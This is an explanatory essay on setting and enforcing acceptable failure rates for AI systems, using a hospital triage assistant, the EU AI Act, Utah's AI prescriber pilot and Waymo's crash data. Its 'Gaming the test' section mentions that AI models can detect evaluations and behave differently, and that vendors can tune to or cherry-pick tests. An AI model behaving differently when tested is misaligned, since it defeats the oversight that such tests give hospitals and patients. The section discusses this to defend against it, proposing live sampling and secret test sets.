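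Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that the law does not clearly define which tools it covers or what makes an auditor independent, so auditors, vendors and employers worked out these definitions among themselves.

The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the city did little to detect violations of its law on automated hiring tools. The city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about these tools did not reach the right department.

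Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, because rejected applicants rarely know that software screened them, let alone how it treated other people. The fines also give employers little reason to publish bad results. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, although each day counts as a separate violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The city could require employers to register all the screening software they use, including any they consider exempt, so that inspectors would know whose audits were missing.

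### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has stronger penalties than New York's law but also lets the company choose the number. It lists emergency patient triage systems among its high-risk uses, so an assistant like the hospital's would probably fall under Articles 9 and 15.

Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify who decides. In practice, the provider (here, the vendor) decides first. Providers check their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring. Outside bodies examine some biometric systems and some products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. A national authority can later disagree, and a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

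Article 15 comes closer to a statistical limit. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used in its instructions for use. The article sets no minimum and doesn't require a confidence bound. Levy and Perl add that neither article specifies the form of the evidence. The vendor could therefore declare only the share of all messages that its assistant gets right, which can hide missed emergencies.

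Still, a buyer can use a declared figure. If the vendor declares a miss rate of 1.5%, the hospital can copy it into the contract, add the population and the confidence level, and hold the vendor to it. The vendor gives the instructions to the hospital, not its patients, so the patients' association would have to ask for them.

Harmonized standards are supposed to fill in the details. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and a provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Standards can specify how to draw a sample, report accuracy or document a decision about risk, but they are less likely to set a limit on missed emergencies. ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and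 it would be even harder to choose one number for a general AI standard that covers triage, hiring and exam grading.

Late standards were a main reason for postponing the rules. Articles 9 and 15 were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved this date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is now 2 August 2028. A European hospital that buys an assistant before the articles apply to it can't rely on either one and has to put its limit into the contract.

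### Does a limit license the harm below it?

The main objection to all these routes is that a numerical limit allows a company to cause some harm. Before the hospital adopted its limit, each missed emergency was a mistake that someone had to explain. Afterward, the vendor can answer that 80 misses a year are within the 2% that the patients accepted, and it has little reason to reduce them to 40.

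US law justifies this worry. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that once the FDA has given a medical device premarket approval, patients generally can't sue under state law by arguing that it should have been safer than the FDA required. If a court treated Levy and Perl's certificate the same way, patients harmed by the permitted failures would bear their losses alone.

The objection also concerns who decides. When a maximum rate is set in an annex or a technical standard, a political choice about whose emergencies matter can look like an engineering detail. Standards committees consist largely of people whose employers can pay for their time, and most patients' groups can't pay for a representative's time. Even reading a standard often costs money, although the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest can require free access to harmonized standards.

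Levy and Perl reply that when a society sets a speed limit, it implicitly accepts the deaths caused by driving at that speed. They argue that stating an acceptable failure rate for an AI system is the same kind of decision, but "explicit rather than implicit, and therefore more honest". The hospital's nurses already miss 1% of urgent messages, or 40 a year, and no patient agreed to that number. Refusing to write down a limit wouldn't prevent any of those misses, and it would leave the vendor or a manager to choose the assistant's miss rate by setting a cutoff that patients never see.

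This reply answers the second part of the objection better than the first. Patients can dispute a published number, provided that they learn of it before the hospital signs. But a speed limit restricts how fast people drive rather than how many pedestrians they may hit. A 2% limit applies to the harm itself, which makes it more transparent than a speed limit but also easier to mistake for permission to cause that much harm.

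Koessler and colleagues observe that every way of deciding which risks are acceptable reflects an ethical view, which people rarely state. Numerical limits fit best with the view that overall welfare matters most. Someone who thinks that each patient has a right to careful treatment won't be satisfied by a good average. Limits can accommodate such views. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable.

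The hospital can also keep the number from becoming a license by saying what it doesn't settle:

> 14. Meeting these limits does not excuse any individual miss. A patient harmed by one keeps every right to compensation.
> 15. The vendor must correct any cause of misses that it can remove at reasonable cost, even if the assistant meets every limit.
> 16. The limits expire after two years. The hospital publishes who proposed each number and why, and asks patients again before renewing the limits.

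Line 15 is based on the British nuclear rule that operators must keep reducing risks that are already tolerable. It is the least enforceable line in the clause because it doesn't put a number on "reasonable cost". The vendor will probably argue about it, but the 2% limit stays in force even if the parties can't agree on line 15.

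## Checking the limit after release

A test result describes one version of a system and the people using it when the tester drew the sample. Both change after release, so the result gradually stops applying. Engineers use the term "drift" for changes over time in the cases a system handles or in its error rate.

The fictional hospital might take over a children's clinic, where parents describe symptoms differently from the adults whose messages the physicians labeled. The vendor might replace the assistant's language model, or the company hosting that model might update it without telling anyone.

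People also adapt to the assistant. Once patients notice that the word "severe" gets a same-day answer, some will use it for a mild rash. The nurses then complain about needless flags, the vendor raises the cutoff, and the assistant misses more real emergencies. In the first weeks, nurses may glance through the "can wait" messages and catch some of the assistant's misses, but after six quiet months they probably won't, so the same miss rate does more harm.

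### Why repeating the test raises false alarms

The release test is poorly suited to checking the assistant every month. Even an assistant that misses only 1% of urgent messages fails the 500-message test more than half the time, so it would almost never pass twelve in a row.

The hospital could instead reverse the burden of proof after release, and switch the assistant off only if a month's results show with 95% confidence that it misses more than 2%. An assistant that misses exactly 2% then has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm each month. Over a year, the chance of at least one is up to

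1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%,

and over three years it is up to 84%. Staff who have seen two false alarms may well ignore a third one that is real.

Some statistical methods remain valid however often someone looks at the results and whenever they decide to stop. One of them works like a bet against the assistant. The hospital starts with a score of 1, doubles it whenever the assistant misses an urgent message, and multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 (a drop of about 2%) whenever the assistant flags one. These factors compare how likely each result is at a 4% miss rate and at a 2% miss rate. If the true rate is 2%, the average factor is

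0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1,

so the bet makes no profit on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A hospital that switches the assistant off at 20 can therefore check the score after every message for years, and its total chance of wrongly switching off an assistant that keeps to the limit is still at most 5%.

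The simple version of this method is slow to detect a rise in the miss rate after a good start. If the assistant misses 10 of its first 1,000 urgent messages, the score falls to about 1/700,000. If the miss rate then jumps to 4%, the score would take roughly another 2,000 urgent messages to reach 20, compared with about 400 from a fresh start.

### A monitoring rule for the hospital

The hospital can fix this by not letting the score fall below its starting point. It can also replace the multiplication with points, which are easier to follow:

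> 17. Each week, the tester draws a quarter of all messages at random, and the physicians label them. The score starts at 0. Each miss adds 34 points, and each urgent message that the assistant flags subtracts 1. The score never falls below 0.
> 18. At 100 points, the hospital warns the vendor and the patients' association, and nurses read every message marked "can wait" until someone has explained the misses. At 200 points, the hospital switches the assistant off.

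Factory inspectors have used charts of this kind, called CUSUM charts (for "cumulative sum"), since the 1950s. The floor at zero gives up the 5% guarantee, because every return to zero starts a new bet. The hospital can still calculate how long the score will take, on average, to reach each level. A quarter of the hospital's messages includes about 1,000 urgent ones a year, which gives these approximate times:

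| True miss rate | Average time to a warning | Average time to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 years | Over 1,000 years |
| 2% (the limit) | 1 year | 11 years |
| 4% | 2 months | 5 months |
| 8% | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |

If the miss rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the hospital will get a warning after about two months and switch the assistant off after about five. In those five months, the assistant would miss about 67 of roughly 1,700 urgent messages, instead of the 33 that the limit allows. Patients should see these figures before they agree to the rule, because anyone who saw only the limit would expect much faster protection.

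Faster detection costs money or causes more false alarms. Labeling a quarter of the messages takes three physicians about 625 hours a year in total, at a minute per message. Labeling all of them would shorten the average time to a stop from five months to just over five weeks, but would take 2,500 hours a year. Keeping separate scores for patients over 65 and everyone else would halve the data behind each score and double the delays.

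The rule is also slow to detect a small increase. An assistant whose miss rate rises to 2.5% would take more than two and a half years on average to reach 200 points. The hospital also needs a renewal test, in which the vendor again bears the burden of proof. It can use the year's labeled messages and renew the assistant's pass only if the assistant missed at most 12 of 1,000 urgent ones. An assistant that misses 2.5% would pass less than 1% of the time, but one that misses 1% would still fail about one year in five. The hospital might therefore give the vendor a few months to supply more data before switching off an assistant that has had no warnings.

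### Utah's staged release of an AI prescriber

A hospital can also limit the harm from drift and untested weaknesses by releasing a system in stages. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments and does not handle severe acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The system then prescribes on its own while a physician reviews every decision afterward, up to 500 patients. After that, physicians check only a sample.

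Nobody has published error counts for these stages. Suppose, hypothetically, that the reviewers find no errors at all and that each patient gets one prescription. The zero-failure rule then gives these upper 95% bounds on the error rate:

| Prescriptions reviewed, with no errors found | Highest error rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| The first 100 | About 3% |
| All of the first 500 | About 0.6% |
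| A later sample of 100 out of 1,000 | About 3% |

The last row shows the effect of lighter review. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check a tenth of them, a month with no errors found rules out only error rates above about 3%, the same as at the beginning, although physicians no longer see most prescriptions. Combining several such months would rule out lower error rates too, provided that the system and its patients stayed the same.

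Reports differ on the reviews in the final stage. ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly reviews of a sample. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) quotes the company as promising to review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. An enforceable rule would state how often physicians draw the sample and how large it is.

The company also has to meet targets before it can move to the next stage. According to Lund, these include 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. If the 95% refers to the observed share, a system that disagreed with physicians in five of 100 cases would pass, although its true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. The target of no serious adverse events is even less informative. Creams for mild acne rarely cause serious harm, so a system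 that often chose the wrong cream would probably meet it.

Agreement also depends on who reviews the decision. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports on a pilot in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions. Physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, and the figure rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed them. With a 95% target, the system would pass only if the second figure were used.

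In Utah's earlier pilot of AI renewals, physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If physicians found no errors in those 250, that would put the error rate for the class below about 1.2%.

Utah's arrangement has two features the hospital could copy. The permission lasts only twelve months, so the company needs a new agreement to continue. The state's contract with the company (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) also lets the company share de-identified patient data with outside auditors whom the state has vetted, for purposes that include "statistical validation". Auditors with this data can check the company's figures.

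### Limits stated against human performance

People often want an AI system to be safer than the humans it replaces, so someone has to keep measuring the humans too. For example, the driverless taxi company Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

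When a limit compares an AI system with "comparable" human drivers, the result can depend on which drivers are chosen. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles across a whole county but three per million miles downtown. A driverless taxi that works only downtown and has two per million miles would look twice as dangerous as the county's drivers, although it has a third fewer injury crashes per mile than people driving on the same streets.

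Waymo's researchers described how they handle this in an earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They took police crash records from the areas where Waymo operates, kept only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, and gave more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. They also adjusted for unreported crashes. US regulators estimate that about 32% of injury crashes do not reach police records, whereas Waymo has to report even minor collisions.

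If the 2026 analysis raised the human crash rate to allow for that missing 32%, leaving out the adjustment would reduce the 82% advantage to about 74%. That would still be a large advantage, but Waymo would no longer meet a limit that required 80% fewer crashes than humans. Such a limit should therefore specify the comparison group and every correction in advance, and someone other than the company should run the calculation.

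Even 270 million miles is too few to estimate the rate of rare events like deaths precisely. US traffic deaths run at roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause only about three over that distance. A company with no deaths over the same distance could rule out only death rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the human rate.

### Why a good average did not protect Waymo

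On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune, several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted.

The state's decision is consistent with the good crash record. Nobody crashed in these incidents, so they did not add to the count of injury crashes. The cars rarely encounter closed freeways, so a rate that covers all driving is weak evidence of how they behave there. Because the cars share their software, a mistake that several of them make at one closure is likely to recur at the next. California limited its ban to freeways, so Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on city streets, where most of the evidence of their safety comes from.

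Regulators who respond to single incidents can also do harm. If California had banned the cars everywhere, more people would have ridden with human drivers, who crash more often, by Waymo's count. An agency can reduce this risk by listing in advance which incidents will lead to an investigation or a restriction, and by limiting any restriction to the conditions in which the incident happened.

The hospital could add such a trigger. If, within a month, the assistant tells two patients with the same life-threatening condition to wait, nurses would start reading every message mentioning that condition's symptoms, whatever the score. The trigger would suit failures like those Ramaswamy and colleagues found with severe asthma.

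If the hospital's patients had asked for an assistant that misses no more than the nurses do, the hospital would lose its comparison group once the assistant took over, because the nurses would no longer read every message. To keep a comparison group, it could have nurses sort a random sample of messages without seeing the assistant's answers. Otherwise it would be comparing the assistant with how the nurses performed several years ago.

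### Retesting after an update

A vendor that improves its assistant every month can't run a 12,000-message test each time. But if the hospital accepts updates without tests, it will soon be using a different assistant from the one that passed.

FDA can authorize changes to a medical device in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The company submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, the performance each must reach, and the benefits and risks of the changes. The required performance is therefore set before anyone knows how the new version will perform. Once FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

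It isn't clear whether these rules apply to Nolla Health's acne system. In ASCO AI in Oncology's report, the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review, since a state can waive only its own laws. Utah's contract more simply requires all the parties to sign a written approval for changes to the safety protocol.

The hospital's plan could allow the vendor to add languages or adjust the cutoff within a set range after a short test, and require the full test for a new underlying model. The short test can be cheap because the old and new versions will agree on most messages. Suppose the tester runs both on 10,000 recent messages and they disagree on 300. Physicians need to label only those 300 to find out how the number of misses has changed:

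| Change from old version to new | Messages | Urgent ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| "Urgent" to "can wait" | 200 | 9 |
| "Can wait" to "urgent" | 100 | 4 |

The new version misses nine emergencies that the old one caught and catches four that the old one missed, for a total of five more misses. If both versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The tester can't conclude that the update is worse, but has good reason to ask for more messages before approving it.

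The hospital should still hold every version to the 2% limit, since small losses can add up. The contract should also require the vendor to keep the model's version fixed and announce every change, because the tester can't compare versions without knowing there is a new one.

### Gaming the test

The longer a limit is in force, the more a vendor can learn about how to pass the test without making the assistant safer. The simplest way to do this is to leave out cases the assistant handles badly. Suppose one urgent message in ten consists mainly of a photo, and the assistant misses 12% of those and 1% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 2.1%, but a vendor that excludes the photo messages as "unsupported" can report 1%.

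A vendor can also tune its system to a test it knows. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned on full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AI developers can get a similar result unintentionally, for instance by training a model on published test questions. AI models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so the error rates measured in a test may differ from those in ordinary use.

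Secret test sets make it harder to tune the assistant to the test. The tester hides the messages from the vendor, reports only whether the assistant passed, and replaces the set regularly. But secrecy also prevents patients and outside experts from checking whether the messages are realistic and correctly labeled. The tester can let them check later by publishing each retired set with the patients' details removed.

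Independent sampling of live use protects against more kinds of gaming. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions by measuring them as the cars drove on ordinary roads. At the hospital, the tester draws messages directly from the records of what patients sent and what the assistant answered, so the vendor can't leave out difficult ones, and the assistant has no test to detect. The tester needs direct access to the complete records, because a vendor that exports them first could drop some messages.

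When a limit depends on incidents that the vendor counts itself, the vendor may under-report them. Reporting fewer misses makes it look safer, so it has an incentive to hide misses or avoid searching for them. The hospital can weaken this incentive by setting a larger penalty for misses the vendor hid than for those it disclosed. It can also compare the vendor's reports with what patients say.

Patients need an easy way to complain, and they need to know that software sorted their message. The hospital could put a button labeled "I think this is urgent" under every "can wait" reply, which would send the message straight to a nurse. Relatives, emergency doctors and interpreters should also be able to report misses, since a patient in an emergency may be unable to write again. The patients' association should receive copies of the complaints so that the vendor is not the only one who knows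 about them.

Complaints reach the hospital much sooner than the results of a sample, and they can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. They can't establish a miss rate, but the random sample can be used to estimate what share of misses they reveal. Suppose the tester finds 20 misses in a year by labeling a random quarter of all messages, and patients had complained about 3 of those 20. That suggests complaints reveal only about 15% of misses, so 12 complaints in a year would suggest roughly 80 misses. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three matches, but it would be enough to challenge a vendor that reported 12 misses as the year's total.
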